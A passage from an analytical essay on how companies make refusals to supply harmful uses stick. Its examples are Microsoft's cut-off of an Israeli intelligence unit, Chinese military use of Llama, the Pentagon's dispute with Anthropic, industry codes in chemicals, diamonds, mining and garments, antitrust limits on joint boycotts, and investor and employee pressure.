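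On 25 September Microsoft announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. It kept supplying other products, such as translation and cybersecurity. In 2026 Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reported that the ministry was still a customer and that Covington's factual findings had not changed. Microsoft had also given the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms.

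The archive had apparently been moved before the cut-off. Sources told The Guardian that the unit took the data out of the Netherlands in early August, within days of the first article and about seven weeks before Microsoft's announcement. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and Microsoft's summary mentions only press reports of a planned move to a competitor. *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that Israeli military officials said they had backed up the data and that the cut-off had not damaged operational capabilities. The officials had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but the evidence still suggests that Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance without doing much to stop it.

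Microsoft's later changes rely mainly on people. It is strengthening its review of national security contracts before signing them, and it has given employees a way to report suspected misuse anonymously. It is also reconsidering how it manages staff security clearances in some countries, perhaps because an employee with a foreign clearance can know about a forbidden use but be unable to tell head office. None of the changes it describes would let it see what a customer stores.

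### Llama and the limits of a licence

Unlike Microsoft, Meta, the owner of Facebook, had nothing to disable when Chinese researchers adapted its Llama model for military work, because it publishes the model's weights. Llama's licence prohibited military use at the time, though Meta has since relaxed the ban. The Japan Times (2024) carried a Reuters report on a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three Chinese institutions, two of which belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers used an early version of Llama with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and informing operational decisions.

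Chinese military researchers adapted Meta's AI model by fine-tuning it on 100,000 military dialogues, according to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*. Meta had already done the expensive work of training the model to use language. Meta responded that military use violated its terms, but it could not close an account or refuse a request because the researchers were running their own copy.

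A supplier in this position can only sue, which would be difficult. Meta would first have to learn of the use, which in this case it could do only because the researchers published a paper. It would then need a court with jurisdiction over an institute of the Chinese military, and would have to prove that the licence was enforceable despite the doubts about copyright in models. Even winning might change little. A judge can order a defendant to delete a file, but nobody can easily confirm that every copy is gone, and damages are hard to calculate for a product that Meta gives away.

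Licence restrictions are harder to enforce when people pass on copies of a model. Klyman reported that more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used the Llama 2 licence. Responsible AI Licenses are another common family of licences for open models. Klyman cites an argument that people who receive a model under one of them have no duty to enforce its restrictions against those they pass it on to, and that the original developer cannot sue those later users.

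Cautious companies may obey a licence that bans military use, but the ban is least effective against foreign armies, the users it most needs to stop.

How much harm ChatBIT did is unknown. The paper did not specify exactly how the military would use it, and the model was small and already dated. Better control by Meta might not have prevented the work, since Klyman's list from April 2024 already included open models from two Chinese developers, 01.ai and DeepSeek. But RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, treated the case as a reason for governments to watch military uses of open models more closely, because anyone can modify them once they are public. A company cannot take back weights it has released, so it has to decide before release whether it wants to keep a use restriction.

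### Whether control makes the supplier a danger

The control that lets a supplier enforce a refusal also lets it interfere with its customer. Wei and Shu (2026) argue the customer's side in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. A supplier can build its own restrictions into a model, change the model's behaviour through an update, or threaten to withdraw it once an army depends on it. It can also leave officers unable to find out why the model refused a request. Even without bad intentions, these problems follow from a company running its product in the normal way for a customer whose mistakes can kill people.

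The Pentagon made a harsher version of this argument against Anthropic. Emil Michael, the official who led the talks, wrote in March 2026 that the company might disable or alter its model during military operations. On 17 March he declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to do so. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the time of the ruling, the government's lawyers were relying on the possibility that Anthropic would "poison" a future version. The court replied that many defence software vendors could try to insert something harmful into an update, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

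The accusation was therefore aimed at the supplier with little control. OpenAI says it runs its own filters and can update them, which gives it more power over a live system than Anthropic had, yet the Pentagon signed with OpenAI. It may have considered the filters harmless because OpenAI had accepted "all lawful purposes", in which case its real objection was to Anthropic's restrictions, not the technology.

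The objection is still sound in general. An army cannot base its plans on a tool that may stop working during an operation. Berger warns that security agencies may avoid private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if cut-offs like Microsoft's become common. He also asks where such a policy would end, since a surveillance unit presumably uses Word and Excel too.

A supplier can reduce the danger by agreeing with the customer in advance on what the filters will block and testing them together. It can also promise not to change the model during an operation and to give notice before withdrawing it. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. But each of these promises reduces the supplier's control. A supplier that has to freeze its filters cannot tighten them when it discovers a new kind of misuse. Giving notice of a cut-off also gives the customer time to copy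 its data, which Unit 8200 did even without notice.

Wei and Shu propose that the customer protect itself by treating every model as replaceable. The state would run its own software around the model, and this software would choose between suppliers, apply the state's rules, keep the records and require human approval for important actions. They have not tested the design, but if it worked, a supplier could leave without endangering an army's operations, which would answer much of the objection. It would also make the refusal less effective, since the army could switch to another company's model the same day.

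## Getting competitors to hold the same line: codes in mining, oil and clothing

A company whose customer can switch suppliers the same day has good reason to want its competitors to refuse too. A shared refusal prevents more harm and costs the company less, because no rival grows by taking the business it turned away.

A joint code can fail because companies sign it and carry on as before, or because companies that never signed take the business. Guarding against one failure tends to make the other more likely, since strict rules with real penalties give firms a reason to stay out, while a code that places no burden on its members can attract a whole industry and change very little. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, uses the economists' terms for these problems. Adverse selection means that the worst performers join to improve their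 image. Moral hazard means that members neglect their duties where nobody can see, and free riding means that outsiders benefit from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it.

Mining, oil and clothing companies have been trying to solve these problems for decades. Most of their codes govern how they operate or whom they buy from, and only a few restrict sales. But a company drafting a joint refusal has the same difficulty binding its rivals.

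### A code without penalties

The American chemical industry provided the classic test when it launched its Responsible Care code in October 1989. Five years earlier, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered when others had accidents. Nash, who has studied such codes, notes that firms can get many of the benefits of a trade association, such as its lobbying, without joining. She finds that associations impose environmental codes only in industries that the public already distrusts.

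The Chemical Manufacturers Association made Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices, a condition of membership. Each member's chief executive signed a yearly self-assessment. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme could work without sanctions. It used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large companies that owned about a third of the plants.

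American law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount. A firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, and the yearly change in that score showed whether the firm was improving faster than its industry.

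Members were dirtier than other firms in the same line of business when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The second result is less certain because it lost statistical significance in a model that allowed for fixed differences between firms. That model could detect an effect only from the few firms that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the code made its members worse, and more confident that it did not make them better.

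The industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period. After 1990 non-members improved faster than before, while members kept to about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it, in which case it worked mainly on companies that had not signed. But their models explain only a small part of the variation in firms' progress, and members may have looked dirtier in 1990 partly because they reported their releases more carefully.

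The code failed partly because it prescribed activities but left each company to decide what results to aim for. The section on pollution required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not say by how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Membership also made firms look alike from outside, so campaigners who might have singled out a bad company could not tell it from the other signatories.

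King and Lenox proposed that informed outsiders should check compliance and impose penalties. They pointed to the American nuclear power industry, whose own safety institute had twice passed its assessment of a member to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown.

The chemical industry adopted only half of this proposal. From 2005 it required certification by an outside auditor, and the American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo these audits. But Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*,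 found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors mainly certify that a company has a management system, and a plant can fully document its system without reducing its pollution.

A company drafting a joint refusal therefore has reason to promise a result that outsiders can observe, such as no sales to a named kind of buyer. Promising a process for reviewing sales would repeat the chemical industry's mistake.

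### Guards, diamonds and World Heritage sites

Oil and mining companies often work in places where soldiers or private guards protect their sites, sometimes brutally. In 2000 the British and American governments, several companies and some campaign groups agreed on the Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights. According to FIDH's *The Voluntary Principles on Security and Human Rights*, the principles were a direct response to abuses by guards and security forces in countries such as Colombia, Nigeria and Indonesia. Member companies commit to assessing the risk of violence around their sites, screening the guards they hire, and reporting credible allegations against the soldiers who protect them.

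The checking relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. The Voluntary Principles Initiative's *Membership Obligations formerly Participation Criteria* (2026) requires each member to submit an annual report by 30 April, publish some information about its efforts every year, and present a review of its successes and difficulties. The secretariat monitors new corporate members more closely. Under the *Engaged Corporate Membership Process* (2026), they agree on a plan with deadlines of generally nine to twelve months, and the secretariat checks their progress after six. This is more checking than the chemical association did in the 1990s, but no outsider routinely visits the sites and publishes an assessment.

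Amnesty International left the Voluntary Principles initiative in 2013 because it thought members were not accountable enough. Victims have had to seek redress elsewhere. Villagers from Aceh, Indonesia, accused soldiers guarding an ExxonMobil gas plant of torture and killings, and reached a settlement with the company in 2023 after 22 years in the American courts. ExxonMobil, which denied the allegations, belonged to the Voluntary Principles for most of those years.

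The Kimberley Process, which certifies rough diamonds, deals much better with companies that would rather stay out. Governments run it and enforce it through their own laws. Every shipment needs a certificate, and participating countries may not trade with countries outside the scheme, so a producer that leaves loses nearly the whole legal market. The Kimberley Process' *Find answers to the big challenges we face* counts 60 participants representing 86 countries, including all the major producers and importers.

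The weakness of the Kimberley Process, the diamond certification scheme, is its narrow definition of conflict diamonds. The scheme began in 2003, after rebel armies in Angola and Sierra Leone had funded their wars with diamonds. Its definition covers only rough stones that rebels or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments, so a government can kill miners and still sell their diamonds with a valid certificate. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army seized the Marange diamond fields and killed around 200 miners. In 2011 the Kimberley Process authorised exports from two companies working there.

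Global Witness, the campaign group that first exposed the trade in 1998 and helped to set up the scheme, resigned as an observer in December 2011. It said that the scheme had also failed to deal with conflict diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and with years of blatant rule-breaking by Venezuela. It thought the certificates had become a way to launder dirty diamonds by mixing them with clean ones. A weak code can therefore do more damage than no code, because it reassures buyers who might otherwise have asked questions.

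The scheme's rules make it hard to correct such failures. Its text, which a 2002 European Union regulation reproduces, lets other countries send a review mission only if the country under suspicion consents. Participants are also supposed to keep compliance matters strictly confidential. They decide by consensus, so any of them can block a change.

The scheme has penalties and has used them. In 2004 it removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than its mines could account for, and in 2013 it suspended the Central African Republic after rebels took the capital. The European regulation adds a penalty for private traders by requiring any trade body that wants official recognition to expel members that seriously break the rules and to publicise the expulsion. Traders in the chemical industry's position would have found that much harder to ignore than mild enforcement.

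Participants in the Kimberley Process have tried for years to widen its definition of conflict diamonds, and failed. IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025) reports that at a meeting in Dubai in November 2025, Western governments wanted the definition to cover violence by state forces, while African producers argued that this went beyond the scheme's purpose. At the start of the next annual meeting, in New Delhi, the head of the diamond industry's council told delegates, "We need a decision on two words," but the meeting ended on 4 December 2026 with the question still open. According to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*, campaign groups complained that governments could not even agree to acknowledge concerns about diamonds financing Russia's war in Ukraine. IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility*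 (2026) lists four decisions that the meeting adopted, all about budgets and leadership.

The Kimberley Process reports that conflict diamonds now make up less than 0.1% of world production. The end of several civil wars explains much of that. The figure also depends on the definition of conflict diamonds, which excludes stones from Marange.

The mining industry's pledge on World Heritage sites is much simpler, because anyone with a map can check whether a mine is inside a listed site. In August 2003 the International Council on Mining and Metals promised that its members, then 15 of the largest mining companies, would not explore or mine in any site on the United Nations' World Heritage list. Shell made a similar promise for oil and gas. Since 2020 the council has also required outside validation of its members' reports on their sites.

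The council has apparently never expelled a company for breaking the pledge, and clear breaches by members are hard to find. The promise was easy to keep, since listed sites cover a very small part of the world's land and a company that mined in one could expect an international outcry.

The pledge has much less effect on companies outside the council. Members make up about a third of the industry, and many smaller or state-owned firms have made no such promise. The conservation group WWF found in 2015 that mines, wells or concessions for them affected almost a third of natural World Heritage sites, and 61% of those in Africa. Governments can also redraw a site's boundaries. In 2012 Tanzania persuaded the World Heritage Committee to remove about 200 square kilometres from the Selous Game Reserve, where a Russian state company that was not a council member planned to mine uranium. After the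 change, its mine was no longer in a World Heritage site.

### What Nike's audits found

Clothing companies have a different kind of leverage because they are the factories' customers. Nike owns almost none of the factories that make its shoes and clothes. In 1992, after reports of low pay and abuse at its suppliers in Indonesia, it adopted a code of conduct and required suppliers to follow it to get orders. The criticism continued, and in 1998 its founder, Phil Knight, conceded that Nike products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime, and arbitrary abuse".

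Nike then built up a large team of inspectors and let Richard Locke, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, study their records. In 2007 Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause published *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?*, which drew on audits of more than 800 factories in 51 countries, along with visits and interviews. Conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse over time. This was discouraging for anyone relying on inspections alone, because Nike was wealthy and its damaged reputation gave it a strong reason to make its audits work.

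A factory's audit score could also mislead. Locke and Monica Romis compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had similar scores. One paid better, trained its workers to run their own production teams and let them refuse overtime. The other did none of this. The audits checked whether each factory met a list of rules and missed most of what mattered to the workers.

Conditions improved more where Nike changed how the work was done. In a 2017 paper, Greg Distelhorst, Jens Hainmueller and Locke examined some 300 suppliers in 11 countries. Nike had trained many of these suppliers in lean manufacturing, which gives workers more responsibility for quality and keeps stocks low. Adopting it reduced serious violations of rules on pay and working hours by 15 percentage points. It had no clear effect on health and safety, perhaps because organising sewing lines better does not necessarily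 remove hazards such as locked fire exits.

Nike's own buying practices undermined its inspectors' work. Its purchasing staff wanted low prices and fast delivery, and a factory that accepted a late change to an order often met the deadline by breaking overtime limits. Most factories also supplied several brands with different codes, so a factory could do without one strict customer if the others kept ordering, just as a prison can do without one drug maker if another will sell.

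Audits done for several brands at once could be just as weak. In August 2012 an Italian firm certified that the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi met an international labour standard. A fire there a few weeks later killed more than 250 people, many of them trapped behind barred windows and locked doors.

### The Accord and the Alliance

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Unions had already written an agreement to make Bangladesh's factories safer. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, had signed it in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo followed that autumn. The agreement was to take effect only when four companies had signed, so neither was yet bound. This condition helps a company that is willing to act but afraid of acting alone, because it can commit itself in public and put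 pressure on its rivals, yet avoid the cost if they do not follow.

After the collapse, the unions revised the text, and dozens of companies signed within weeks. The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh was a binding agreement between clothing brands and two international union federations. Independent engineers would inspect every supplier's factory and publish the results. Each brand had to stop buying from a factory that refused to make repairs, but it also had to agree to prices that let a cooperative factory pay for the repairs. If the unions thought a brand was breaking its promises, they could take it to arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award.

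Some large American retailers would not accept this. Gap said publicly that it would sign if the unions weakened the provisions on legal liability. In July 2013 it joined Walmart, Target and others in founding the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which the companies controlled. The Alliance also inspected factories and published its findings, but no union was a party to it, so none could sue a member under it.

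| | Accord, 2013–2018 | Alliance, 2013–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | More than 200 brands, mostly European, and two union federations | 29 companies, mostly North American |
| Factories covered | More than 1,600 | About 700 |
| Share of required repairs completed by the end | About 85% | 93% |
| Remedy against a factory | Every signatory must stop buying from it | Every member must stop buying from it |
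| Remedy against a brand | Binding arbitration, enforceable in court | Expulsion |

By its own figures, the Alliance finished a larger share of its repairs than the Accord. The comparison is not quite fair, because the Accord covered more than twice as many factories, and it had passed 90% of its repairs by the time it handed over its work in Bangladesh in 2020. The two programmes also shared several hundred factories, so they sometimes counted the same repair. In 2016 four labour rights groups used the Accord's public reports to check 175 of the shared factories and found that 62% still lacked safe fire exits. These groups had signed the Accord as witnesses and wanted it to look better than the Alliance, but they relied on engineers' reports that anyone could read.

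The Alliance's record is the best evidence that a code can work without letting outsiders sue its members. But the Accord operated alongside it throughout, and journalists constantly compared the two. An American retailer that fell behind would have strengthened the case for the Accord, which it had refused to sign. It is therefore hard to know how the Alliance would have performed without the Accord.

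Unions used the right to arbitration only twice. In 2016 the two federations brought cases against two brands, accusing them of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time and failing to help pay for them. The arbitrators ruled in September 2017 that the cases could go ahead, and both brands settled within months. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories. The brands' names remained confidential, so the settlements did little harm to their reputations. Still, the two cases probably made the threat of arbitration more persuasive to the other signatories.

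The Accord then met opposition in Bangladesh, where factory owners resented it and a court ordered it to close its Dhaka office. After a long dispute, the new RMG Sustainability Council, which factory owners control jointly with brands and unions, took over the inspections in June 2020. The brands' obligations moved into a separate agreement, the International Accord, which took effect in September 2021 and kept binding arbitration. Its signatories extended the model to Pakistan in 2023. That November they renewed the agreement for three years, with provision for three more, which would extend it to 2029.

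Independent research suggests that workers benefited. In a 2023 paper, Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath compared garment workers with other Bangladeshi workers before and after the collapse. They found that working conditions in the garment industry improved substantially, with no sign that wages fell as a result. They could not separate the effect of the Accord from those of the Alliance, the government's reforms and a 77% rise in the minimum wage in December 2013.

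Laura Boudreau's experiment with the Alliance's members gives cleaner evidence about a narrower question. The members chose at random which of 84 factories to press first to set up the safety committees that Bangladeshi law required. The factories under pressure complied better with the law and became somewhat safer, and Boudreau found no harm to wages, employment or productivity. So companies acting together could enforce a law that the state had neglected, even without giving unions a right to sue.

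The main objection is that the same brands kept pushing down prices. Mark Anner of Pennsylvania State University calculated in 2018 that the price brands paid for Bangladeshi clothing had fallen by 13% since Rana Plaza. Inflation had cut real wages by more than 6% since the minimum wage rise of 2013. Brands were also demanding faster delivery. A factory owner then has to pay for new fire doors out of a shrinking margin, and may save money on wages and overtime, which the Accord did not cover.

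Anner's figures do not show that the safety gains disappeared. A factory that has installed a fire door or strengthened a column keeps it after the price falls, although it may neglect the maintenance. Wages are easier to squeeze, since an owner can do it every month. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the Accord made garment work decent much more than the claim that it made the buildings safer. It also exposes a gap in the agreement, which bound each brand separately, and in vague words, to pay enough for repairs. Only two disputes tested that duty. The brands could hardly have solved this by agreeing on a common price, because competition law generally forbids buyers to do that.

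The other limit was that the two programmes did not inspect most factories. Researchers at New York University counted more than 7,000 factories and workshops making clothes for export in 2015, several times the number inspected. Many were subcontractors on no brand's list. A factory that lost its Western customers could also look for work from brands in countries where no company had signed.

### When refusing together breaks the law

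A company may normally decide for itself whom to supply, but agreeing on this with competitors can be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including group boycotts, in which competitors agree not to deal with a particular customer or supplier. European and Brazilian law contain similar prohibitions.

The features that make a code effective can also make it look like a cartel, and good intentions are a poor defence in court. In the 1930s American dress designers in the Fashion Originators' Guild refused to sell to shops that stocked cheap copies of their designs. The Guild sent inspectors into shops, kept a list of offenders and fined members who supplied them, so it had the checks and penalties that Responsible Care lacked. In 1941 the US Supreme Court held the arrangement illegal and said that the wrongfulness of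 copying would not excuse it. King and Lenox mention such law as one reason the chemical association could not punish its members more harshly.

American courts have since become less strict about some boycotts. They condemn the worst agreements without examining their effects, but since 1985 the Supreme Court has generally treated boycotts this way only when the firms have market power or control something their competitors need. Courts judge other agreements by weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. A group of small firms that refused one customer with plenty of alternatives would have a reasonable defence, but its refusal would prevent very little.

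The Supreme Court has also protected a political boycott, ruling in 1982 for black residents of a Mississippi county who had stopped buying from white merchants to demand equal rights. In 1990 it denied the same protection to lawyers in Washington who had refused to take poor defendants' cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers stood to gain from the higher fees, though they argued that better pay would mean better defence. Companies that jointly refuse a profitable sale on moral grounds fall somewhere between these cases, and no ruling clearly settles whether the law protects them.

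Companies run much less legal risk when each decides separately. Each drug maker adopted its own ban on sales for executions, and a court will not infer an illegal agreement merely because rivals made the same choice. Anthropic's rivals accepted broad terms when the Pentagon demanded "any lawful use", but if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had agreed to reject that demand, the Pentagon could have accused them of a boycott. A company that wants rivals to match its refusal can publish its reasons and contract wording for them to copy, but it should not ask them to promise to do so.

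Brazil's soy moratorium shows how much a joint refusal can achieve and how a government can end one without banning it. In 2006, under pressure from campaigners and foreign customers, the largest soy traders agreed not to buy soy grown on newly cleared land in the Amazon. The cut-off date was later moved to July 2008. Traders handling about 90% of Brazil's soy took part, so a farmer who cleared forest had few other buyers. Satellite images showed which fields were new.

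A study published in *Science* in July 2026 estimated that the soy moratorium had cut deforestation in at-risk areas by 35% in its first decade without hurting productivity, according to Sá Pessoa (2026) in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*. Some of the clearing moved elsewhere. De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), in *Reviver a Moratória da Soja*, describe ranchers who sold or leased their pasture to soy growers and used the money to clear cheaper land in remote parts of the Amazon or in the Cerrado, the savanna to its south. They favor keeping the agreement and closing such loopholes.

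Many farmers hated the moratorium because it shut out soy from any newly cleared land, even though Brazilian law lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property. Brazil's competition authority, CADE, began investigating the traders as a suspected cartel and in August 2025 ordered them to suspend the pact. A judge blocked that order within days, as Mongabay's *Brazilian court restores Amazon soy moratorium for now* (2025) reported. On 30 September CADE's tribunal upheld restrictions on the traders, including on collecting and sharing information, but delayed them until 1 January 2026, according to CADE (2025). Without shared information about which farms had cleared land, the traders could hardly have run the moratorium.

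Mato Grosso, the largest soy-producing state, and other soy-growing states also passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from companies that took part in the Soy Moratorium. Soterroni recounts in *Weakening The Soy Moratorium In Brazil* that the industry association representing the largest traders announced in the first days of January 2026 that it was leaving. The headline of Machado da Costa (2026), *STF julga regra que tirou tradings com R$ 4,7 bilhões da Moratória*, links the traders' departure to R$4.7 billion.

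The traders' legal victory came seven months too late, after every trader bound by the moratorium had left, according to The Brazilian Report's *The Supreme Court saved the Soy Moratorium. The traders had already left*. On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court held that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered an end to the court and antitrust cases against it, but it also upheld the state laws that penalise companies for taking part. CADE closed its cartel investigation the following week, as MLex's *Brazil's CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling* (2026) reported. The study in *Science* estimated that the moratorium's end could lead to up to 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over the next decade.

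The states had raised P, the expected penalty in the inequality for a lone refuser, for every member at once. Joining with rivals had kept each trader from losing business to the others, but it did not protect them from a government that could tax them all. It may have made them an easier target, since one law could reach the whole group.

AI companies face a similar legal question about slowing development. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

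The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement. Statements by several chief executives that they favour a slowdown do not prove one by themselves, but public statements can serve as evidence if each company was inviting the others to hold back and the others did. A slowdown would also be harder to defend than a refusal to sell for one harmful use, because it would give every customer a less capable product than competition might have produced.

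Companies can bind their rivals more safely by asking for a law. Since 1961 the US Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby the government together, even for rules that would restrain competition. A law also binds firms that would never have signed a code. Until it passes, the companies must still compete as usual, and each must decide alone what it will refuse to sell.

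## Keeping up pressure from customers, investors and staff

When a company refuses alone, no rival can make it keep its promise, and often no court can either. The main pressure on it to keep refusing is then G in the earlier inequality, the profit it would lose if customers, investors and staff turned against it for supplying the harmful use.

Breaking a refusal costs the company something only if somebody notices, cares and can impose a cost. A rough estimate multiplies the three:

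expected cost of a breach = n × s × c

Here n is the chance that the breach becomes known, s is the share of people who would then act, and c is the profit the company would lose if everyone acted. Suppose a company makes $100 million a year in profit from customers who might object, 4% of them would leave over a breach, and a breach has a 50% chance of becoming known. The expected cost is $2 million a year. If secrecy cuts that chance to 5%, the expected cost falls to $200,000 a year, even though customers care as much as before.

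Each group has a different weak point. Employees often hear of a contract before outsiders do, but managers can ignore a few hundred objectors in a large workforce. A large investor can get a meeting with management but rarely knows where the product ends up. Consumers can leave in minutes, but most of them know only what is in the news that week.

### Investors and the sale of Mylan's shares

Reprieve, the London group that advised Lundbeck, alerted investors in drug companies to the use of the companies' products in executions. It also used each new refusal to press the companies that had not yet refused, warning them that they belonged to an "ever-smaller group" and risked becoming the states' "go-to" suppliers, with lawsuits and bad publicity to follow. The business their rivals turned away was worth almost nothing and brought unwelcome attention, so these companies did not gain from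 it as firms in most markets would.

In September 2014 Alabama adopted a new execution method that included rocuronium bromide, a paralytic. *Mylan faces investor pressures over use of drugs in US executions* (Ward, 2014) reported that, according to Reprieve, the American generic drug maker Mylan was the only approved producer without controls. Reprieve raised this with DJE Kapital, a German asset manager, which sold all its Mylan shares that month. NBC News put the sale at $70 million, and The Star (2015) at $60 million. DJE's managing director, Jens Erhardt, told NBC that if clients found out about such a holding, "we have problems with our clients". Another DJE employee told The Star that Mylan had not answered the firm's questions.

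Nobody had shown that Alabama possessed any of Mylan's rocuronium, and Mylan would not say whether the state had any. The company said it sold only through "legally compliant channels" and announced no new controls.

Mylan was then worth somewhat under $20 billion, so DJE had held less than 0.5% of it. Selling shares also takes no money out of a company, because another investor buys them. The sale mattered mainly as news. Maya Foa of Reprieve spent a week in New York that October urging American investors to press Mylan too.

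Mylan had meanwhile arranged a merger that would move its tax home to the Netherlands, which gave opponents of the death penalty a new place to complain. In March 2015 Bart Stapert, a Dutch lawyer, complained to the Dutch office that handles cases under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. The office can mediate and publish its findings but cannot fine anyone. According to the OECD's *Mylan N.V. and an individual, Mr. Bart Stapert*, Mylan replied that an American office should hear the case and that it could not impose the controls Stapert wanted.

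The Dutch pension manager ABP sold its shares in Mylan, while PGGM, which invests for Dutch healthcare workers, kept talking to the company. ABP held €25 million of Mylan shares when it first raised the matter in 2014. Fierce Pharma's *Dutch pension fund pulls out of Mylan amid death penalty drug concerns* reported that ABP had cut this to €9 million by August 2015, when it learned that a Virginia prison had Mylan's rocuronium in stock and sold the rest.

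On 30 September 2015, a year after DJE's sale, Mylan (2015) announced that it would restrict distribution of certain drugs, as Lundbeck had, and stop supplying any customer who broke the restrictions. In April it had called controls of this kind impossible. Virginia was due to execute a prisoner the day after the announcement. Mylan had asked the state for assurances about its drug, received no reply and demanded the drug back.

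The pensions magazine IPE noted that Mylan did not directly credit anyone with its decision. ABP's exit, PGGM's talks, Stapert's complaint and the discovery in Virginia all fell within a few months, so nobody can tell which of them moved the company. They probably reinforced each other. An investor who sells loses any further influence, but the sale makes it more believable that investors still in talks with the company will sell too.

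Few corporate promises are checked again after the publicity ends, but the Dutch office followed up on Mylan's. In September 2017, almost a year and a half after closing the case, it found that the company had carried out the agreement in full. Foa's *Dealing with medicines misuse in execution by lethal injection* lists recommendations to other manufacturers, including checking sales data every month or two and writing to officials in states that carry out executions.

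Pfizer's investors failed to get a shareholder vote on its distribution controls, but then got much of what they wanted. In November 2015 New York State's pension fund asked Pfizer to let shareholders vote on a proposal for a report on the flaws in those controls. Arkansas had bought potassium chloride with the label of Hospira, Pfizer's new subsidiary, even though Hospira restricted sales to prisons. Pfizer answered that the matter was ordinary business and that the use of its drugs in executions had not been "a consistent or sustained topic of widespread public debate". Staff at the SEC, the American securities regulator, agreed on 1 March 2016 that Pfizer could leave the proposal off the ballot (SEC, 2016).

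Ten weeks later Pfizer announced its tighter controls, including the certificate for government buyers, which its earlier published policy did not mention. In a statement in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* (2016), Reprieve gives investors, particularly the New York fund, part of the credit. Reprieve had reason to flatter investors it hoped to enlist again, but the timing makes its claim plausible.

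All of this pressure worked on companies that earned almost nothing from executions. Investors would have found it much harder to press a company whose profits depended on the sale, because their own returns would have suffered too.

### Google's staff in 2018 and 2026

Google's employees have objected to military work in two large protests, with opposite results.

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
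| The work | Analysing drone footage for Project Maven | Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose" |
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 at first, about 1,000 a week later |
| Share of the parent company's staff | About 5% | About 0.5% |
| Stage of the contract | Already running | About to be signed |
| Rivals | Amazon and Microsoft were seeking military work | OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms; the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic |
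| Result | Google let the contract expire | Google signed within about a day |

According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal*, the first 580 signatories of the second letter included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, as well as senior researchers at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini. The signatories asked Google to reject all classified work. The company told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Resignations at DeepMind have since brought the deal more scrutiny but have not undone it.

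One explanation is that engineers have become easier to replace. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Maven, as saying that layoffs and cost-cutting have left staff across the industry with less power. This is consistent with a third of the first signatories asking to stay anonymous for fear of retaliation. But the argument is weaker for DeepMind's senior researchers, whom rival laboratories would like to hire. It is also a better explanation of why so few people signed than of why managers felt free to ignore those who did.

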